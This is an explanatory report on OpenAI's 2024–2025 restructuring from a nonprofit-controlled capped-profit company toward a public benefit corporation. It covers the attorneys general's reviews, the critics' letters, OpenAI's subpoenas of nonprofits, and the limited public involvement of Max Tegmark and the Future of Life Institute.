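# Max Tegmark and OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, 2024–2025

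## What did OpenAI plan to change?

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also began as a nonprofit, and Conn posted its founding press release on FLI's website the day it came out (*OpenAI Announced*, 2015). The legal form mattered to people worried about AI safety because it gave the final say to a board with a duty to the public and none to investors, which could hold back a system that would have made money.

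In 2024 OpenAI began trying to turn its business into a different kind of company. It announced a plan in December 2024, replaced it in May 2025 after talks with two state attorneys general, and completed a version of the new plan in October 2025.

### The structure OpenAI started from

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on December 8, 2015. The certificate of incorporation, which accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California's charity registry, stated that its charitable purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. A nonprofit must legally use its assets for its charitable purpose. The certificate irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to this purpose and ruled out private gain. If OpenAI dissolved, whatever remained after its debts were paid would have to go to another charity or to a government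 for public use.

The 2015 certificate does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 OpenAI was describing its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and in April 2020 it amended its certificate to include that wording. Its business plans changed more than its wording. In 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authorities that it would not take part in developing commercial products and planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

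Donors gave OpenAI $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024), but OpenAI estimated in 2019 that AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion. So in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money and offer employees something like startup equity.

A profit cap limited investors' returns. In the first round the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. A 100-fold cap matters only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, which is the outcome OpenAI said it was planning for.

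The nonprofit had more control over the for-profit than a shareholder would. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the management company that ran the for-profit, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the OpenAI Charter, its public statement of principles, took priority over their returns. OpenAI had promised in the Charter, among other things, to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead.

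OpenAI did not address the ownership of AGI in its 2019 announcement, but it did in its later terms with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion that year. Under those terms, the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licenses to OpenAI's technology would then end.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented these arrangements to Congress as safeguards. In *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*, he described an "unusual structure that ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission." He listed five provisions, which are quoted at length in Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees opposing the restructuring. The nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit. The nonprofit's directors had a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation, to advance its mission, and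 its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." Most directors were independent and held no equity. Profits were capped, and AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern."

Six months later the board used its power and removed Altman. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that virtually all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, that he soon returned as chief executive, and that OpenAI then added five independent directors. The nonprofit therefore had real legal control, but the staff could make it very hard to use.

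### The December 2024 plan

Altman confirmed in September 2024 that OpenAI was considering a new structure, and on December 27 the company published its plan. The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. OpenAI said the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old for-profit for shares in the new one, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine. The nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

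OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise capital. It argued that rival companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and that investors willing to supply money on that scale wanted conventional shares. It also complained that, under the 2019 structure, the board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the for-profit. The second complaint is odd given Altman's testimony, which described control as the nonprofit's first purpose.

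OpenAI did not mention the profit cap when it described the future company, but its plan to issue "ordinary shares of stock" made a cap unlikely. According to Fortune (2024), both the limits on returns and the special treatment of AGI would probably change.

Altman later objected to the way people described the plan, telling a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, "We never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything" (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, 2025). His statement was accurate but incomplete. The nonprofit would have continued to exist, with a large endowment, but the original proposal would have removed it from overseeing the for-profit's activities, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main issue was control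 of the business, and the December text is clear that the nonprofit would have lost it.

Billions of dollars in investment depended on the change. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Japanese investment company SoftBank then agreed to invest up to $40 billion, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The first $10 billion was due in April 2025. The second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had recapitalized the for-profit by the end of the year (or early 2026 in some circumstances). Otherwise it would be $10 billion, which would cut the total in half.

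SoftBank's condition called for a recapitalization of the for-profit's "economic waterfall," the order in which profits flow to the different holders. The published terms did not require the nonprofit to give up control of anything. OpenAI's lawyers similarly said that many potential investors had declined to take part because the old structure did not offer traditional, easily understood equity. On this evidence, the investors' demand was about how they would be paid. A plan that gave them ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in charge could, at least on paper, have met that demand.

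### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider workers, customers or the public only so far as doing so ultimately serves shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, but it does not rank them.

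Enforcement is weak. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so a member of the public could not sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting humanity. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the October 2024 valuation, 2% of OpenAI was worth about $3.1 billion. If a case reaches court, the law protects any decision that was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

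A Delaware court applied that protection in July 2026, after OpenAI had finished its restructuring. The case concerned a rescue financing that would have let two lenders to a student-loan company raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. In a conventional company, the directors would have had to seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. The court dismissed the suit because this rule does not bind a PBC's board, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The ruling gives firm legal protection to PBC directors who want to put a mission ahead of price, but no added incentive to do so. OpenAI's 2019 structure had ranked the mission above profit by contract, whereas a PBC formed on the statute's default terms would have let directors decide how to weigh the two.

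### Why two attorneys general had a say

State attorneys general supervise charities because a charity has no owners to protect its interests. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." California's attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in the state and ensuring that nonprofits follow their articles of incorporation. This authority extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as the attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states.

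Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Jennings wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking to see the terms of any deal before it closed, so that charitable assets would not pass to private interests "without due consideration," as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive full value for its stake. According to Business Standard, Jennings also told a federal court about the review in late December, in an amicus brief (a submission by someone who is not a party to the case). She filed it in a suit to block the change brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owned a competitor.

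Jennings could have challenged the plan in court, and because SoftBank's deadline was the end of 2025, even a slow challenge would have been expensive. But the offices supervise only the nonprofit and its board, so their authority over the business depended on that board running it. Not For Private Gain argued in April 2025 that if the PBC took over under the December plan, the development of AGI would move out of the offices' reach.

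### The revised plan of May 5, 2025

OpenAI changed its plan within weeks of that letter. On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and become a large shareholder in it. Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The for-profit would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit.

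OpenAI planned to drop the profit cap and have everyone hold ordinary stock. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies."

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told California how the nonprofit would control the PBC. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. The lawyers also wrote that "details remain to be determined," and many were still undecided. The table compares the two plans, as OpenAI had publicly described them by mid-May 2025, with the safeguards in Altman's 2023 testimony.

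| Safeguard in the 2023 testimony | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | Ends; the PBC runs the business | Continues, through the power to appoint and remove PBC directors |
| Directors' duty to put the mission first | Three-way balance under PBC law | Three-way balance under PBC law |
| Profit cap | Ordinary shares; no mention of a cap | No cap |
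| Majority-independent board | Not stated for the PBC | Not stated for the PBC |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI had not given the size of the nonprofit's stake, saying only that financial advisers would support the figure. It also had not said whether the PBC would honor the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, or what would keep the nonprofit's voting power from being diluted later.

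The largest gap concerned the directors' duty. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025), a follow-up letter to the attorneys general, called the revision a possible step in the right direction but pointed out that choosing a company's directors does not change their duties. A PBC director appointed by the nonprofit would have to balance the same three interests as one appointed by investors. If that director favored profit in a decision, the nonprofit could dismiss the director, but the replacement would face the same facts and have the same duty. The critics proposed a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation placing the mission above every other interest. As of May 2025, OpenAI had not said whether it would add one.

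## What did Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute say and do?

Tegmark appears to have made no public statement of his own about OpenAI's restructuring. His only known involvement in the dispute was signing an August 2025 open letter that asked OpenAI to explain its plans. FLI has criticized AI companies for years, but mainly for how fast they build powerful systems and how little outside control they face.

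FLI's monthly newsletter, the natural place for a comment, did not mention the restructuring either just after OpenAI published its plan or in the month OpenAI completed the change. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 in Review* (2024), sent out on December 31, four days after the plan was published, covered the year's campaigns and Tegmark's latest media appearances, but the staff may have written most of it before the plan came out. Timing cannot explain the omission from the October 2025 issue, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Its closest item was a podcast episode in which Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, discussed how AI companies are transforming. The headlines and summaries in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter archive from May 2024 to January 2025 do not name the restructuring either, although FLI was clearly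 watching OpenAI, since its August 2024 issue advertised an item on reports that the company's safety team had shrunk by half.

### What FLI was campaigning for

FLI's best-known intervention was an open letter published in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, that called for a pause in the development of more powerful systems. The letter warned of profound risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence," according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Critics accused FLI of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of more immediate harms. The proposed pause would have applied to charities and companies alike.

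In 2024 FLI turned much of its effort to legislation. It backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to take extra precautions against catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, the same month Altman confirmed OpenAI was considering a new structure. FLI led its next newsletter with the veto and, in the headline, accused Newsom of caving in to Big Tech.

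That autumn, at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Tegmark argued that companies should build "Tool AI," meaning helpful systems that people can control, instead of AGI. This position fits awkwardly with a defense of OpenAI's original structure, because the nonprofit existed to see that AGI turned out well, and its board oversaw an attempt to build it. Someone who thinks that no one should be building AGI could still want a nonprofit board in charge of the attempt, to restrain it. But that would be a second-best remedy, because OpenAI would still be trying to build AGI.

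The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came closest to addressing corporate incentives in its 2024 AI Safety Index. It asked an independent panel of experts to grade six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI. The panel judged every company's strategy inadequate for keeping AGI safe and under human control. According to FLI's summary, the reviewers repeatedly observed that companies could not resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners on safety without independent oversight. These are the panel's judgments, which FLI chose to highlight, and the summary does not specifically address OpenAI's governance.

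The reviewers described what is often called a race to the bottom. A developer that spends six months on safety tests may lose customers and investors to one that spends six weeks, so each has a reason to test less than it would without competitors. The usual remedy is legislation, because it can bind every competitor at once.

The argument applies only partly to corporate form. If profit pushes companies to cut corners, then removing a profit cap and weakening a board that can say no should make the problem worse, which is a reason to oppose what OpenAI planned in December 2024. Yet the panel found OpenAI's strategy inadequate that year, while the nonprofit still had full control and investors' returns were capped. On FLI's own evidence, the old structure had not been enough. A board that holds back a product lets rivals get ahead, whatever its legal duties are, and no choice of corporate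 form for OpenAI would have restricted its competitors.

### Encode's brief of December 2024

Other people made the safety case against the restructuring in detail. On December 29, 2024, two days after OpenAI published its plan, the youth-led advocacy group Encode (2024) filed an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit, asking the federal court in Oakland, California, to block the restructuring. Encode, then called Encode Justice, had previously worked with FLI on a campaign against deepfakes.

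Encode argued that the nonprofit's control came with a commitment to put humanity's interests first, while a for-profit successor would have to balance the public benefit against investors' interests. It said the transfer would undermine two safeguards, the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it, and the nonprofit board's ability to take emergency action in the public interest.

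Encode also argued that no price for the nonprofit's stake could make up for losing control over a technology that OpenAI itself expected to transform society, possibly within a few years.

Two prominent AI researchers supported the brief for different reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, argued that OpenAI had taken tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it drop its promises when they became inconvenient would set a bad example for others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the board was surrendering "the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk," and with it the board's reason for existing. Hinton and Russell later signed an FLI statement on superintelligence, so they are allies of Tegmark's on the wider question. But the arguments about OpenAI's structure are theirs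 and Encode's, and Encode did not mention Tegmark or FLI in its announcement of the brief.

Encode has received money from FLI, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. Without the date and size of the grant, it is unclear whether FLI was a large or small supporter, or whether its money helped pay for work on OpenAI. Funding Encode also does not make FLI a party to every brief Encode files.

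### The letters of 2025

Neither Tegmark nor the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is among the printed signatories of Not For Private Gain, the April 2025 letter asking the attorneys general to stop the restructuring. FLI does not appear to have written separately to either attorney general or to have filed anything in Musk's lawsuit. In 2026 it announced an amicus brief in the New York Times' separate case against OpenAI.

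On August 4, 2025, Tegmark signed a letter to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain organized it with The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labor and nonprofit organizations. More than 100 people and groups signed, including over 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members, according to Encode (2025).

Tegmark probably signed the letter, but the evidence is weak. *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*, an article reposted on NamePros, a forum for domain-name traders, lists "Max Tegmark of MIT and the Future of Life Institute" among the signatories. Its English reads like a machine translation, and it gives the number of questions in the letter as eight, while Encode gives it as seven. Encode's announcement names only a few notable signatories, so Tegmark's absence from it is little evidence that he did not sign. The article mentions the Future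 of Life Institute as his affiliation, which does not show that the institute also signed.

The seven questions covered:

- whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put its charitable mission first;
- whether the nonprofit would lose power over the business;
- whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest;
- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits;
- whether OpenAI would commercialize AGI;
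- whether it would still honor its Charter;
- whether it would release the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the for-profit.

In May, OpenAI had partly answered the questions about control and profit caps, but not those about AGI or the Charter. Without the legal documents, outsiders also could not check its promise of continued control.

The organizers worried that OpenAI might lift the profit cap even for investors who had already accepted it. They also objected to an earlier, unpublicized change under which the cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would double in about four years and reach about 600 times in ten. A higher cap would leave less profit for the charity, even without a restructuring.

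The tone was harsher than the requests. Al-Sibai reported in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* that the signatories described themselves as the "legal beneficiaries" of OpenAI's mission and complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom." This was a real difficulty in the deal, because OpenAI was deciding both what the charity would give up and what the business would gain, and the people it was meant to benefit could not see the terms.

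The letter asked OpenAI for disclosure, so a person could sign it while believing that OpenAI might have good answers. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's executive director, said the organizers were trying to take OpenAI's leaders at their word. Tegmark's signature is good evidence that he was worried about the mission and wanted the terms made public. It is weaker evidence that he thought OpenAI had already abandoned its mission, and it does not show what structure he would have accepted.

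FLI asked for much more in its own campaign that autumn. On October 22 it released the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of that month's newsletter. The ban would apply equally to OpenAI whether a charity or its shareholders controlled it, which may help explain why FLI spent so little of its public effort on the restructuring.

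### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI subpoenaed FLI as part of its court battle with Musk. By mid-October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI had received these legal demands for documents or testimony, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* named six of the recipients: FLI, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

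OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was involved with these groups or funding them. Its leaders seemed to suspect that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, were behind their critics, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which drew on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Both men run companies that compete with OpenAI. Founders of the groups denied taking money from either man, according to the report on MEXC.

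Some of the demands went well beyond funding. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's officer had served a subpoena at his home. It sought his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI transparency law that Encode had supported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Questions about Musk's money are clearly relevant to a lawsuit against Musk, but it is much less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a transparency bill.

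Calvin concluded that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that Encode had three full-time employees and called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He also praised OpenAI's safety research and said he used its products. Other recipients told NBC News that the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation, and some current and former OpenAI employees publicly criticized the company's tactics. An OpenAI executive responded on X that there was "a lot more to the story."

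In its October newsletter, FLI celebrated the passage of SB 53 but did not mention the subpoenas. OpenAI kept pressing the case against Musk after completing the restructuring. In April 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked both attorneys general to investigate what he called "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to block it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

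### How close is FLI to Musk?

OpenAI had more reason to ask FLI about Musk than to ask most of the other groups. Musk is an adviser to FLI, according to the same report on MEXC, and Reuters called the 2023 pause letter a "Musk-backed campaign" in its headline. FLI has also given money to Encode, which filed a brief supporting the injunction Musk wanted. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably ask whether Musk had influenced Encode through FLI.

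These ties do not show that it did. An adviser does not necessarily direct an organization's spending, and nothing in the public record shows Musk paying for Encode's brief or asking FLI to oppose the restructuring. If Musk had wanted to use FLI against OpenAI's plan, he got little from it. FLI's president signed one letter, and the institute itself published very little. The panel that FLI assembled in 2024 also graded both OpenAI and Musk's own AI company, xAI, and found both companies' safety strategies inadequate. The ban on superintelligence that FLI proposed in October 2025 would apply to both.

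## Did the plan abandon OpenAI's charitable mission?

Not For Private Gain, the open letter that critics sent to the two attorneys general in April 2025, makes the fullest argument that the plan abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed first, and the other signatories included law professors, three Nobel laureates and nine more people who had worked at OpenAI. They argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose legally binds it and that nonprofit control of the business secures that purpose. They also argued that the directors of a PBC would owe the public no duty that anyone could enforce on its behalf, and that no sale price could make up for the loss of control.

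OpenAI's most detailed defense is the letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general on May 15, 2025, in response to a different petition, from a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The lawyers wrote ten days after OpenAI revised its plan, so they defended only the version in which the nonprofit keeps control. OpenAI's arguments for the December 2024 plan are in its earlier statements.

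### What the charitable purpose covers

The signatories began with OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, not the purpose itself. They quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it." They also relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware ruling which held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An act that clearly threatens the purpose is outside the charity's legal powers, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

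OpenAI agrees that it has a binding mission, but its lawyers told California that the charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's financial interests in the for-profit, and that nobody had diverted those. In 2019 the nonprofit had transferred other assets in return for a stake that an independent valuation found fair. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI took a charity's property, but a weaker one to the April letter, which was mostly about what the nonprofit's directors may agree to. The directors' duty comes from the certificate, regardless of who owns the technology.

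Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter. At trial, OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that his donations had come without conditions and so had created no charitable trust for him to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claim without ruling on its merits (Fortune, 2026). The attorneys general can enforce the certificate itself without showing that anyone made Musk a promise.

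Only this first premise can be linked to Tegmark. Al-Sibai reported that the August 2025 letter, which Tegmark probably signed, referred to OpenAI's "legal duty to prioritize" its mission. The signatories also asked whether the nonprofit would lose power. This suggests that they valued nonprofit control, but doesn't show that they thought only control could secure the mission. There is no record of Tegmark endorsing the arguments about PBC directors or the sale price.

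### Did raising money require giving up control?

OpenAI itself once argued for nonprofit control. When it created the capped-profit company in 2019, it said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Delaware already had PBCs, and when asked at the time why OpenAI had not chosen one, Brockman replied that it needed custom rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit." Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had promised something stricter than an ordinary commercial structure, had benefited from the promise, and now wanted to drop it under the kind of pressure it was meant to withstand. It did not argue that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

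OpenAI's best reply is that control over a company that has fallen behind does very little to protect the mission. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Rivals were also offering researchers lucrative pay. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not compete for money and staff, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

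OpenAI cited its need for capital in defending both plans, but to justify different things. In April 2025 it was still arguing that it had to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise funds, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). The signatories replied that OpenAI had never explained why a simpler capital structure required this. Less than three weeks after their letter, OpenAI announced a plan with ordinary stock and continued nonprofit control, which largely conceded the point. The need for capital is a serious argument against the profit cap, but it was a poor argument for removing the nonprofit's control, the most important change in the December plan.

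SoftBank's finance chief said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed" under the revised plan, as Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). Investors may never have needed the nonprofit to give up control, or they may have thought the control it was keeping was too weak to worry about.

The capital argument also holds only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building AGI before its competitors do. The signatories doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release schedule and had failed to give a safety team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. They wrote that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity was the main thing that set it apart from its rivals, and the December plan would have removed that duty from the business. They also expected OpenAI to cite competition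 from China, and answered that a charity worried about China could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American developer or to the government.

This is the strongest part of the letter. A charity cannot easily justify giving up the feature that makes its success desirable by arguing that it will then be more likely to succeed. But OpenAI did the things on the signatories' list while the nonprofit was in full control. The signatories acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote and answered that the attorneys general should enforce the existing commitment.

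### Who could hold a PBC to its mission?

Under the 2019 structure, the for-profit's operating agreement stated that its duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." The nonprofit's board managed the for-profit, and the attorneys general could act against that board. The December plan would have ended this arrangement and left enforcement to large shareholders, who would usually have had financial reasons to want more profit. According to the follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain (2025), there is no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware PBC's public benefit, even though the law is more than a decade old.

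OpenAI defended the December plan by saying it was adopting "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic" and xAI, according to a statement quoted in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The comparison shows that a PBC can attract investors and that companies with serious safety ambitions have chosen the form, but it does not answer the objection, because neither Anthropic nor xAI began as a charity. Becoming a PBC adds a public purpose to the duties of an ordinary company's directors, whereas at OpenAI it would have replaced a duty that came first with one that directors could weigh against profit. OpenAI's own lawyers weakened the comparison a month later by describing xAI as a PBC "that does not have a charitable mission."

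The May revision gave OpenAI a better reply, because the nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Fortune (2025) noted that this would make OpenAI unique among the AI companies organized as PBCs. OpenAI's lawyers accused the nonprofit coalition of misrepresenting the company's intentions by saying that it proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. Lovely pointed out that eliminating that control had been OpenAI's publicly understood plan when the coalition wrote.

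The critics did not think the power to choose directors was enough. Their follow-up letter quoted a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court decision, which held that a majority of votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control." Under the existing structure, the nonprofit managed the for-profit directly and could, in principle, stop a product launch itself. Under the new plan, it might have had to wait for the PBC's directors to make a bad decision and then dismiss them. The attorneys general would also have had less power over the company. This objection was sound on the terms OpenAI had published by May, but the agreements of October 2025 required the PBC's directors to put the mission first in safety and security decisions.

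### What was control worth?

The signatories asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit, founded to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial, that sold its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 to fund other good causes. They argued that, however high the price, the nonprofit would have given up its best means of doing what it was founded to do. They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. By their account, the court found that even a premium for control would not have been adequate compensation. That ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California, but it shows that the argument has worked before. Encode had made a similar argument about price in its December brief.

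OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced charities in history. It made this promise for both plans. In May, its lawyers gave examples of projects that could grow, including a $50 million program to give 15 institutions research grants, computing funds and access to OpenAI's models.

A large endowment could do a great deal of good, but the promise of one has two weaknesses as a defense of the December plan. First, the work in health care and education that OpenAI proposed is legally a different purpose from safe AGI. OpenAI could have met this objection by dedicating the money to AI safety, though the signatories doubted that any sum could buy as much influence as the nonprofit already had. Second, the new shares were to replace the nonprofit's existing financial interest in the business, and OpenAI put no value on control, so the nonprofit might have given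 up control for nothing.

Under the May revision, the nonprofit would not be selling control, so the question of price largely goes away, but the revision would still affect who gets the profits. Suppose an investor put $1 billion into OpenAI's first round, which had a 100-fold cap, and the investment returned $300 billion. The investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would receive $200 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $300 billion. If the investment returned only $80 billion, the cap would make no difference.

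Later investors negotiated lower caps, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits" by then, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Under an eight-fold cap, a $1 billion investment that returned $20 billion would send $12 billion to the nonprofit. A 20-fold return is very large, but a company could achieve it without transforming the world economy, so the lower caps could have produced money for the charity in much more ordinary futures than the 100-fold cap would. The nonprofit's new shares would make up for some of this loss, but outsiders could not tell how much without knowing the size of the stake.

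### What OpenAI told the people it hired

Some of OpenAI's staff had joined partly because of the nonprofit's role. On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy, asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit. According to the brief, OpenAI regularly assured employees that nonprofit control was "critical" to its mission, and Altman said the same at a staff meeting around the end of 2020, as Firstpost reported. Some recruits had turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep development ethical, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

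Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief, finding that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court. But OpenAI did not dispute this part of the account. In their May letter, its lawyers quoted the brief approvingly as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission, including its statement that the structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent." Two pages later, they argued that the same structure was making it hard to compete for capital while rivals were bidding heavily for staff. Both claims could be true if idealistic researchers mattered most in 2019 and conventional shares mattered more by 2025.

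The brief is good evidence that OpenAI used its structure as a promise and that people gave up other jobs because of it, but poor evidence that the structure worked. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, declared that the Charter had been a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth." Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose money if Musk won. If he is right about the Charter, OpenAI broke its promise to its employees, but the public had less protection to lose than the April letter implies.

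### How much could the nonprofit have prevented?

If competition pushes every developer to cut corners, as the experts on FLI's 2024 panel feared, a well-intentioned board may not be able to do much about it. The best test came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Its legal power to do so was not in doubt, but Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress.

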